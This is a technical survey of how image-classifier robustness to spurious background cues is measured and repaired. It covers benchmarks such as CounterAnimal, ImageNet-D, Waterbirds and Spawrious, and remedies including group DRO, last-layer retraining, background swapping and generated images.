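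Those losses are still large, but bigger models generally lost less. Five times as much training data barely helped one mid-sized model, which lost 20.9 points after training on 400 million pictures and 20.0 after training on 2 billion. The same model lost 14.4 points after training on 2 billion pictures that had gone through a stricter quality filter.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models did. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on captions gives no special protection against spurious cues, and they support this with a theoretical argument and experiments on artificial cues. The comparison on CounterAnimal is weaker evidence, because they used a CLIP model to choose the pairs of backgrounds. If they had used an ImageNet classifier instead, it might have done worse. The dataset is still used, for example in *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues,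 2026), a benchmark of methods for removing a concept from a model's internal representation of a picture.

### Generating pictures and keeping the hard ones

Zhang and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-D, with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". The images cover combinations that would be slow and expensive to photograph.

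The generated pictures were easy to classify. A large CLIP model was 95.8% accurate on those with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet. To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four chosen models all got wrong. People then checked whether each picture showed the intended object, because the generator sometimes produced something else. In the final round, 679 paid workers agreed on 91% of their judgements. The filtering and checks left 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 test backgrounds.

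Models outside the chosen four also did badly on these pictures. ResNet-101 was 12.6% accurate, against 67.7% on ImageNet, and another CLIP model scored 21.9%. MiniGPT-4, a 2023 chat model that accepts pictures, scored about 72%, but it only had to choose between the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP scored highest, so guessing would have given 50%.

The low scores show that different models share many of the same failures. The large CLIP model got about 96% of the unselected pictures right, so the low scores aren't evidence that unusual backgrounds usually make a classifier fail. A score on ImageNet-D is best read as a measure of how well a model classifies pictures that were hard for older models.

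Selection also makes it difficult to test what caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues kept each background picture because several models failed on it, so almost any change to it is likely to help. When Rubinstein and colleagues cut the objects out of these pictures, placed them on plain grey and enlarged them, the accuracy of a CLIP model rose from 17.6% to 68.0%. This suggests that the backgrounds caused many of the failures, but selection may explain part of the gain. On Mixed-Rand, where nobody selected pictures for failure, the same treatment raised accuracy only from 91.9% to 95.2%.

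Both improvements also came partly from using the true label. The program divided each picture into regions and kept the one in which the classifier gave that label the highest probability. When it chose the region without using the label, accuracy was 60.4% on ImageNet-D and fell to 88.6% on Mixed-Rand, below the score for untouched pictures.

### What the CounterAnimal gap consists of

Photographs taken against different backgrounds often differ in other ways too. In CounterAnimal, the common group of flamingo photos shows the birds on water, and the uncommon group shows them against the sky. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so its shape is different too. In 2025, two research teams tried to work out how much of the accuracy gap between the common and uncommon groups is caused by the backgrounds.

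Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds with the same method, cutting out each animal, greying its surroundings and enlarging it. If the backgrounds were the whole cause of the gap, the two groups should then have been about equally easy to classify. For a large CLIP model, the gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, or to 8.8 when the program chose the region without using the label. The backgrounds therefore explain less than half of the gap, and their share may be smaller still because enlarging the animals also evened out differences in their size.

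They repeated the test with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input, and the gap shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence about the background's role, because the background was still in the picture and could have influenced the model.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) classifies each error individually. Its method groups similar patches of a picture, hides one group at a time from the model, and measures how much the picture's match with the predicted label drops. The resulting map shows which areas supported the prediction. If those areas lie mostly in the background, the method counts the error as background-driven.

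The tested CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the uncommon ones. The background caused only 6.2% of the errors in the first group and 7.3% in the second. These errors affected about 2.0% of the common photographs and 3.4% of the uncommon ones, so they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. Across both groups, 60.4% of the errors were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah.

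The two groups agree that CounterAnimal overstates the effect of backgrounds, but their estimates differ widely, at roughly 1.4 and 6.5 points. They tested different CLIP models, though the difference in methods probably matters more. Suppose a model scores jaguar and cheetah almost equally, and open grassland leads it to choose the wrong one. The map will mostly highlight the animal, so Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals. Removing the grassland could correct the label, in which case Rubinstein and colleagues would count the error towards the background. The 1.4-point estimate is therefore likely to be too low, while the 6.5-point estimate may be too high because of the enlargement.

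Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a test in which such factors vary one at a time. It starts with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image-editing model places each object in 20 settings, giving 33,000 pictures. Each picture then gets 11 variants, with changes such as scale, viewpoint, position and rotation, bringing the total to 396,000.

Replacing only the backgrounds lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by 23.8 points on average. The drop was small for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The comparison was with unedited photographs, so the editing itself may have caused part of the loss. Without Mixed-Same, the same comparison in ImageNet-9 would have put the background's effect at 19.9 points.

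Comparisons among the edited pictures avoid most of this problem. A CLIP model that was 62.2% accurate on the new backgrounds fell to 32.6% when the scale changed as well and to 30.3% when the viewpoint changed. The share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.7% to 30.2% with the change of scale, but only to 17.1% with the change of viewpoint. The other 17 CLIP models mostly showed the same pattern. Models appear to rely more on the background when objects are small, while an unfamiliar angle seems simply to make the object harder to recognize.

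### Object size and position

Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. In ImageNet, the object occupies about half of the picture on average and is seldom in a corner. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested the effect of changing the object's size and position. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted each object onto both its original background and a random one, at three sizes and in either the centre or the top right corner.

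For ConvNeXt-Base, the most accurate of the five networks they tested, centred objects gave these results:

| Object's share of the picture | Own background | Random background | Difference (points) | Difference with traced outlines (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 39.5 | 32.2 |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 | 30.1 |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 | 24.9 |

Random backgrounds did more harm when the object was small. They lowered the network's accuracy by 12.4 percentage points when the object filled a quarter of the picture and by 39.5 points when it filled a sixteenth. Position mattered less than size. Moving the smallest objects from the centre to the corner lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 50.1% on their own backgrounds and from 20.2% to 15.0% on random ones.

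The last column gives some reason for caution about the first result. In the main experiment, Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles, which included some of the object's original surroundings. Larger rectangles showed more of these surroundings, which may have limited the drop in accuracy for larger objects. When the researchers pasted only the traced object, accuracy fell by about the same number of points at all three sizes. The relative drop was still greater for small objects. Accuracy on a random background was 70% lower than on their own background, compared with 37% lower for the largest objects. This version is also imperfect, because the outlines were often poor for thin objects such as insects.

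Further training suggests that the small objects were not too small to recognize, and that the original network had made poor use of the information in the pictures. On random backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 got 11.8% of the smallest centred objects right. After training on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background, it got 54.6% right, compared with 62.3% on the objects' own backgrounds. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups did about as well on average as ordinary further training.

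The drop in accuracy also depends on the choice of backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues made a harder version with scenes that ConvNeXt-Base could identify without the object, such as volleyball courts and canoe trips. Even for centred objects at the largest size, accuracy was 83.2% on their own backgrounds and 45.4% on the misleading ones, a difference of 37.8 points. This version uses only ten classes of object, mostly dogs, so this difference isn't strictly comparable with the 12.4 points in the table.

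Object size and background are also correlated in ordinary photographs. Fatima and colleagues removed the objects from ImageNet pictures and found that ConvNeXt-Base could still identify some classes from what was left. Objects in these classes tended to be smaller and less central, though the relation was weak. Comparing different classes, or different photographs of one class, can therefore make an effect of object size look like an effect of the background.

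### Checks to run on a new test

A new test needs a matched control, a set of images processed the same way but with backgrounds typical of the object. For pasted images, the control uses a background from another image of the same class, as in Mixed-Same. For edited or generated images, the same program places the object in a typical setting. Photographs have no seams to control for, but they still need to be matched, so a polar bear on grass should be compared with a polar bear on snow in a similar pose, seen from a similar angle and distance.

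The builder should then make a version of the images with plain grey backgrounds, keeping each object's size and position the same, and measure the gap again. Cropping and enlarging the object, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, changes its size as well as its background. If the typical and unusual groups still differ, the objects themselves are not equally easy to classify, and only the part of the gap that disappeared can count as evidence about the background.

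Test builders should balance object size and position between typical and unusual backgrounds before testing any model. If they control placement, they can easily do this by drawing size and position at random and using the same draws for both groups. With photographs, they need to record how much of the frame the object fills and how far it is from the centre, then select pictures so that the groups match. Reporting results separately for small and large objects also helps, since a single average depends on how many of each the test contains.

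If a model helped choose the images, its score on them should not be treated as a result, and neither should a comparison between related models and other kinds of model. Keeping a random sample of the pool before selection solves much of this problem with little extra work. For ImageNet-D, such a sample would show readers that the hard images come from a pool on which CLIP was right about 95% of the time.

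## Building training sets with a known false correlation

In photographs like those in CounterAnimal, other things change along with the background. Researchers can avoid this problem by building their own training set and planting a spurious cue in it. They then know which pictures contain the cue, so they can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when the cue points to the wrong answer. They can also train several methods on the same flawed data and compare the results. (Builders of game environments plant confounds for similar reasons.)

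The builder has to choose one or more cues (UrbanCars has more than one) and decide how closely they track the label and how many counterexamples to leave in the training set. The validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, may or may not contain the same correlation. The test set has to break the correlation, either by including each combination of cue and label equally often or by reversing which cue goes with which label.

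### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, the standard early example, from a collection of bird photographs covering 200 species. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". Using outlines supplied with the photographs, they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean or lake, or of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each class got the matching background. In the test set, half of each class did. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, and Zaigrajew and colleagues give the resulting group sizes:

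| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues used the dataset to test a remedy called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the error on whichever group is doing worst instead of the average error:

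minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for its average loss, a measure of error, on the training pictures of group g. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. The gain was limited because the network could fit every training picture, which left almost no loss to reduce in any group. A strong penalty on large weights prevented this perfect fit and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. Also adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, raised it to 90.5%. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training concentrates on the small groups.

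With the same weight penalty, an ordinarily trained network scored only 21.3% on its worst group. How good a remedy looks can therefore depend on how researchers tuned the network they compare it with.

One of several known faults in Waterbirds is class imbalance. Landbirds make up 77% of the training pictures, so a classifier that favours the more common class will do badly on waterbirds on land, as will one that relies on the background. Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which just balancing the two classes removed most of the difficulty.

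Some labels also appear to be wrong. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as waterbirds, though all three are land birds. Their names all contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns may have caused the mistake. At about 29 test pictures per species, these three would make up roughly 7% of the waterbirds in the test set. A classifier that labelled every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds, and one that had learned the wrong labels could score higher.

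The birds also tend to be near the centre of the picture, which gives classifiers an unintended cue. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested two methods on off-centre birds. Worst-group accuracy fell by 18.2 points for iFAM, which learns which parts of a picture to use. It fell by 10.6 points for their own method, which crops each picture around the areas that a separate pretrained network attends to most.

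### How many counterexamples to leave

Waterbirds also exists in a version whose training set has no counterexamples at all, which *AIM* (2025) describes as the most extreme challenge. Removing the 240 counterexamples takes away only 5% of the training pictures, but it changes which remedies work. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same type of network, ResNet-50, on both versions and measured worst-group accuracy:

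| Training method | With counterexamples | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Training with object outlines (Chang and colleagues, 2021) | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining give more influence to the rare groups, so they cannot work when those groups are missing. When the correlation is perfect, the labelled pictures alone give a classifier no reason to use the bird rather than the background. The method in the last row still works because it also uses an outline showing which part of each picture is the object. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, which also separates the object from its background, reached 92.2% without counterexamples.

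Setpal and Liu (2026) report a similar pattern in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. After ordinary training without counterexamples, a network was 98.5% accurate on birds against their usual backgrounds and 38.4% accurate on birds against other backgrounds. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network followed the background more often than the bird. Penalizing the network for using evidence from outside the bird's outline raised accuracy on the other backgrounds to 79.1% and lowered accuracy on the usual ones to 94.4%.

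The size of the effect varies between experiments. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ordinary training scored 64.9% on the worst group with a 95% correlation and 46.4% with a perfect correlation. A training set with a few counterexamples tests how well a method uses rare evidence, while one with none tests whether the method can use information from outside the labels.

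### Validation and test sets

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set as well as the test set. Their validation set has about 1,200 pictures, including 133 waterbirds on land. With the training set's proportions, it would have only about 14 such pictures, too few for a reliable measurement. They point out that a real validation set would usually be a random part of the training data, and they expect this would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

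A balanced validation set also gives researchers help they may not have in practice, because they must already know the cue to build one. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, call the need for group labels in validation data a strong assumption. Their method finds possible cues in automatic descriptions of the training pictures and uses them to choose settings without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts remedies by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. Scores are easiest to compare within one of these categories. Even then, a method that uses no group labels can benefit from a balanced validation set, because half the pictures are counterexamples and plain average accuracy therefore favours classifiers that ignore the background.

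For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues chose settings using held-back training data that still contained the false correlation. This is closer to real use, but it gives little guidance because every method they tested was 98% to 99% accurate on new pictures with that correlation, whether or not it stayed accurate when the correlation changed.

Average accuracy also depends on how researchers weight the test groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, while Roder and Schweighofer count every test picture equally. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on Waterbirds by the first method and 50% by the second. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weighting, so it is safer to compare across papers.

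### Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues built Spawrious partly because group DRO already did so well on Waterbirds. Spawrious contains 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain). With four classes, random guessing is right only 25% of the time. They chose dog breeds because breeds are harder to tell apart than unrelated objects.

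A program filled in a template with a breed, a setting, a time of day and sometimes a fur colour and a pose, and Stable Diffusion generated a picture from each description. Stable Diffusion sometimes left out the dog, so a second model captioned every picture, and the researchers kept only those whose captions contained important keywords, such as "dog". Filtering for "dog" removes landscapes with no dog, but it would not remove pictures of the wrong breed.

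The dataset has two kinds of correlation. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background and all four share another. The training data comes in two parts, called environments, with 97% of each breed on its usual background in one and 87% in the other. In the test set, every breed appears on a background that it never had in training, usually one that belonged to a different breed. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds, the other two breeds share two others, and the test swaps them. The hard level of each version looks like this:

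| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulldog | Jungle, some beach | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain, some beach | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow, some beach | Desert | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert, some beach | Jungle | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |

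In the one-to-one version, the beach pictures show all four breeds in equal numbers. The classifier therefore has to identify the breed in these pictures from the dog itself, and a method for reducing reliance on the background can give them more weight. The many-to-many version has no such pictures. A beach or snow background always appears with a bulldog or a dachshund, so the classifier needs the dog's features only to tell those two breeds apart and never has to learn how a bulldog differs from a labrador. In the test pictures, the background always matches the wrong pair of breeds.

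In the many-to-many version, balancing the data does not help, because the four breeds are already equally common and so are the combinations present in training. Comparing the two training environments doesn't expose the problem either, because the pair of breeds is perfectly linked to the pair of backgrounds in both. In the one-to-one version, the change from 97% to 87% between environments is a hint that the background is unreliable.

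Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by searching random combinations of breeds and backgrounds and grading them by how well an ordinary classifier did. They offer no theory of why some combinations are harder. The order of difficulty can change with the network or the measure. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, ordinary training scored 34.5% on the worst group of the medium one-to-one level and 71.7% on the worst group of the hard one.

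### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table below gives average test accuracy on all six levels. The 2023 results are from Lynch and colleagues and the 2026 results from Roder and Schweighofer, except for the best remedies on the medium and hard many-to-many levels, which are from Setpal and Liu. All the trained networks are ResNet-50s or close variants.

| Level | Ordinary training, 2023 | Best remedy, 2023 | Ordinary training, 2026 | Best remedy, 2026 | CLIP, not trained on Spawrious |
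| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 89.7% | 93.3% | 96.9% | 93.4% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 85.8% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 67.8% | 80.4% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 68.9% | 74.9% | 88.7% | 92.8% |

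Remedies have improved greatly, especially on the harder many-to-many levels, where the best ones now use outlines of the object. But ordinary training also scored 4 to 27 points higher in the 2026 experiments than in 2023, so some of the progress probably comes from training details. The ranking of remedies also depends on the network. In 2023, the method MMD-AAE had the best average of six on ResNet-18, a smaller network, but almost the worst on ResNet-50.

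Rammohan and colleagues achieved the highest recent score on the hard many-to-many level, 94.0%, with 85.4% on the worst group. They cropped each picture around the likely object and classified the crop with a version of CLIP that had not been trained on Spawrious. Average accuracy understates how much trained ResNet-50s can still improve, since the best worst-group accuracy in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison was 66.7% on this level.

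Rammohan and colleagues measured the highest recent worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, 96.4% with group labels and 96.1% without. That leaves little room for improvement, especially if some labels are wrong. A simple classifier on top of a large pretrained network, DINOv2, scored 92.8% without any remedy, slightly more than the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with their best-tuned group DRO in 2019. Waterbirds can therefore no longer show much difference between remedies applied to the strongest networks, though the version without counterexamples remains difficult for many methods.

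### What a planted cue can show

A planted cue shows how well a method handles one correlation of known strength, but it is less clear how well the same method will do on other datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun compared published results for 22 training methods in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of natural photographs.

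They argue that three things determine how much a spurious cue adds to a task's difficulty: how strongly it tracks the label, how easy the cue is to learn, and how easy the core feature is to learn. The builder sets the first directly, but the other two also depend on the network. To capture all three, they train one network normally and another with more weight on pictures from small groups, then compare how well the two predict the labels in the worst test group:

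K = log [ P(labels | reweighted network) / P(labels | ordinary network) ]

A high K means that the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that NICO++ is hard for other reasons. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built Citybirds, a clone with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land, and its K matched that of Waterbirds.

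Someone with a new dataset could therefore measure its K and choose the remedy that does best on the most similar benchmark. This method gave the best result on five of eight datasets, though often by only about a point. On one dataset, it did about 8 points worse than choosing by average score. It also requires group labels, so the cue must already be known.

Roder and Schweighofer's Spurious Vehicles dataset shows how much difficulty can vary when the correlation has the same form. It pairs sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks with four settings in a many-to-many pattern, as Spawrious does with dogs. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way were only 37.9% accurate, about half their accuracy on Spawrious's hard many-to-many images. Perhaps the vehicles are harder to tell apart than the dogs, or their settings are easier to recognize. Natural cues could be easier or harder to learn than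 the planted cues in either dataset, so the accuracy a classifier loses on such datasets is a poor estimate of what it would lose elsewhere.

Stable Diffusion draws the dog and its setting together, so the setting may affect the dog's fur, lighting or pose. Replacing the background would then leave part of the cue in the picture. The training and test pictures also come from the same generator, so if an artifact accompanies a breed in both sets, the test would not reveal that a classifier relies on it. Pasted pictures, such as those in Waterbirds, prevent the setting from affecting how the subject is drawn, but they have visible seams.

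If a model never trained on the confounded pictures, a high score shows that it can recognize the subjects in those settings, but not how it would respond to confounded training. CLIP, for example, scored 92.8% on Spawrious without training on the planted correlation. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that it does well because dog pictures are common in its training data. On Waterbirds, the same model scored 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can follow written instructions, scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background, and much lower without that instruction.

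## Repairing image training sets by rebalancing, background swaps and generated images

Someone who finds a spurious cue in their training set will want to try the easiest repair first, which is changing how much weight each group gets in training. The next step is retraining part of the network, and the last is making new images.

Researchers usually test these repairs on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) counts only 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training pictures, so gender is a cue for hair colour. The MetaShift training pictures show cats on beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test pictures show both animals with shelves.

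### Rebalancing the groups already present

Three simple ways to balance a training set are to drop pictures from the large groups, draw pictures from the small groups more often, and give the small groups more weight in the loss. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods for unbalanced classes, and the methods work the same way for groups.

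Balancing Waterbirds by dropping pictures leaves 224 of its 4,795, because the smallest of its four groups has only 56. A network trained on such a set still does well. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects results in which this resampling had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% for ordinary training. Group DRO, which keeps all the pictures, scored 91.4% and 88.9%.

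Both methods need a group label for every training picture. The Just Train Twice method avoids this by training one network briefly, then training another with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. It scored 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, but the researchers used group labels in the validation set to choose its settings. Without those labels, it scored 40.6% on CelebA, no better than ordinary training, according to figures Luo and colleagues cite.

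Balancing only the classes doesn't require knowing the spurious cue. It sometimes helps, but Hill and colleagues cite earlier work in which worst-group accuracy fell substantially after researchers dropped pictures from the larger class in Waterbirds or gave the smaller class more weight in CelebA.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on the background may have failed to learn what the birds look like, or it may have learned this and given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished these cases by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and testing them on the same birds against plain grey:

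| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, normal test | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any counterexamples could recognize the birds once the background was removed. A picture's score for a class was also roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the fault is mostly in the last layer, which adds up the features that the rest of the network extracts.

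The repair is to train the network as usual, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. The rest of the network stays fixed, so this is logistic regression on 2,048 features per picture. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used about 500 pictures from the validation set. Because there were fewer pictures than features, they added a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Without the penalty, it was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA.

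On Waterbirds, much of the network's ability to recognize birds came from earlier training on ImageNet. A network with only its ImageNet training and a new last layer scored 88.7%, while a network that started from random weights scored 53.9% after the repair. CelebA is much larger, and a network without ImageNet training still reached 85.0% on it. The repair therefore depends on the network having learned core features from some good source. The lack of such a source could be a rare problem for photographs of animals but a common one for specialized images.

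Counterexamples can also help more when they are saved for training the last layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% when the researchers trained both the network and its new last layer on the same images of blond men, and 89.0% when they saved those images for the last layer. A network fits the counterexamples it trains on, so their features stop resembling those of new counterexamples. On Waterbirds, a network trained without counterexamples reached 89.9% when its last layer was trained on some. The much lower 15.1% that Roder and Schweighofer measured is for a last layer that was also trained without them.

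Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even if the new set is as unbalanced as the old one. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones, separately for the two stages of training. Retraining gave significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. They traced the earlier successes to hidden forms of balancing, such as giving more weight to pictures that were hard for the network to classify. Retraining on a few hundred balanced pictures should therefore give a large gain, but a random held-out sample is unlikely to be enough.

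Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the repair on ImageNet-9, where the background cue occurs naturally. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer for the nine classes. When they fitted this layer to ordinary photographs, the classifier was about 92% accurate on objects on a black background and 86% on Mixed-Rand, where each object has a background from a random class. Fitting the layer to Mixed-Rand training images improved both results and accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings. The share of predictions that stayed the same when the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%.

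The share of Mixed-Rand pictures that the classifier labelled with the background's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. The 14.8% is higher than the original classifier's total error rate, so it probably includes correct answers for objects whose random background came from their own class, which happens about one time in nine. The improvement may therefore be bigger than it looks.

Training a new last layer can't always compensate for what the earlier layers have learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on images with altered textures, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

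### Swapping backgrounds

When a training set has no counterexamples, they have to come from somewhere else. Automated Background Swapping, which Roder and Schweighofer introduced in 2026, makes them by taking the training pictures apart and putting them together differently:

1. A person marks which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain part of the object. One person did this for 287 Waterbirds pictures in a little over four hours.
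2. A small network, the detector, learns from these labels to find the object in all the other training pictures. A strict threshold is used to cut out the bird with as little background as possible. A looser one removes every square that might contain part of the bird from the background.
3. A pretrained network fills the holes in the backgrounds.
4. During training, a program repeatedly picks a bird, rotates, resizes and moves it, and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The label is always that of the bird.

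Ideally, half the backgrounds would be land and half water, but the program has no labels showing which are which. Instead, it picks one of the two bird classes at random and takes the background from a picture of that class. Because almost all waterbirds are on water and almost all landbirds are on land, the mix is close to even.

When the program was given the type of each background, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.2% without counterexamples and 93.8% with them, so the swapped pictures almost fully made up for the missing counterexamples. On Spurious Vehicles, which has no counterexamples, ordinary training scored 9.5% on the worst group, group DRO 4.8% and background swapping 87.2%. Replacing the detector's outlines with perfect ones raised the score for background swapping to 90.1%.

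Spawrious was harder to repair. Background swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3% on its hard many-to-many level, but made no real difference on the easy one-to-one level (88.9%, against 89.1% for ordinary training). One possible reason is that a generated dog may still show the lighting of its original setting.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested which steps need care, and found that labelling does. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when they marked a square as "bird" only if the bird filled it completely, but barely changed when they marked every square that the bird touched. It is therefore safer to include doubtful squares when labelling by hand. Grids of 8 by 8 or coarser also did much worse. The infilling method matters less, since filling each hole with the picture's average colour scored only about 2 points lower than using a neural network.

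Standard ways of varying the training images are no substitute for background swapping. Mixing images together and changing their colours lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% on the version of Waterbirds without counterexamples. However, background swapping does not address cues on the object itself, so it would not help with CelebA, where the cue is the person's gender.

### Generating the missing groups

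An image generator can alter the object as well as the background. It can also produce many bad images, so a method needs a way to choose which images to generate and which to discard. Two recent methods do this very differently.

*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) presents Diffusion Driven Balancing, which keeps a picture's background and repaints the object. The method starts with the pictures that are easiest for an ordinary classifier, because these nearly always contain the cue. Of the 1,300 landbird pictures it selected from Waterbirds, 1,292 had land backgrounds. A segmentation model then locates the bird, and Stable Diffusion repaints that area to produce a waterbird on land. The researchers trained a new word for each class on 20 to 40 example pictures so that Stable Diffusion could paint that class.

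A repainted picture x′ then has to pass two tests, both of which use the ordinary classifier:

keep x′ if ψ(x′) < Ψ and ρ(x′) > P

Here ψ is the probability that the classifier still assigns to the old class, and Ψ is its average for real training pictures of that class. A picture that fails the test comparing ψ with Ψ has probably not changed enough. The quantity ρ measures how much the repainted area contributes to the score for the new class, and P is a threshold. The test comparing ρ with P catches pictures in which something changed, but not into the right animal.

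The tests removed 531 of the 1,300 repainted landbirds and 393 of the 1,112 repainted waterbirds. On MetaShift they removed 299 of 400 pictures in which a dog should have become a cat, often because the dog was tiny or missing in the original. Without this filtering, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds, from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA, and from 81.2% to 80.6% on MetaShift. One weakness is that the filtering uses the flawed classifier itself. If the classifier relies heavily on land backgrounds, it may reject a good picture of a waterbird on land, which is the kind of picture the training set lacks.

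SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, needs neither a segmentation model nor group labels. It uses CLIP to sort the pictures of each class into clusters that look alike. The pictures in most clusters share a background (or, in CelebA, a gender). Stable Diffusion learns a new word for each cluster, and SAGE uses these words to generate new pictures of each class, choosing each cluster with probability inversely proportional to its size. This doubles the size of the training set. The researchers estimate that it also raised the share of training pictures showing waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%.

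SAGE also generates a second, smaller set with equal numbers from each cluster, and uses it to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy shows how much each part contributes:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generated pictures added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained on generated pictures | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
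| Both | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from the last layer. Generated pictures worked better for this than real training pictures balanced across the same clusters, which gave scores of 80.8%, 69.0% and 67.9%.

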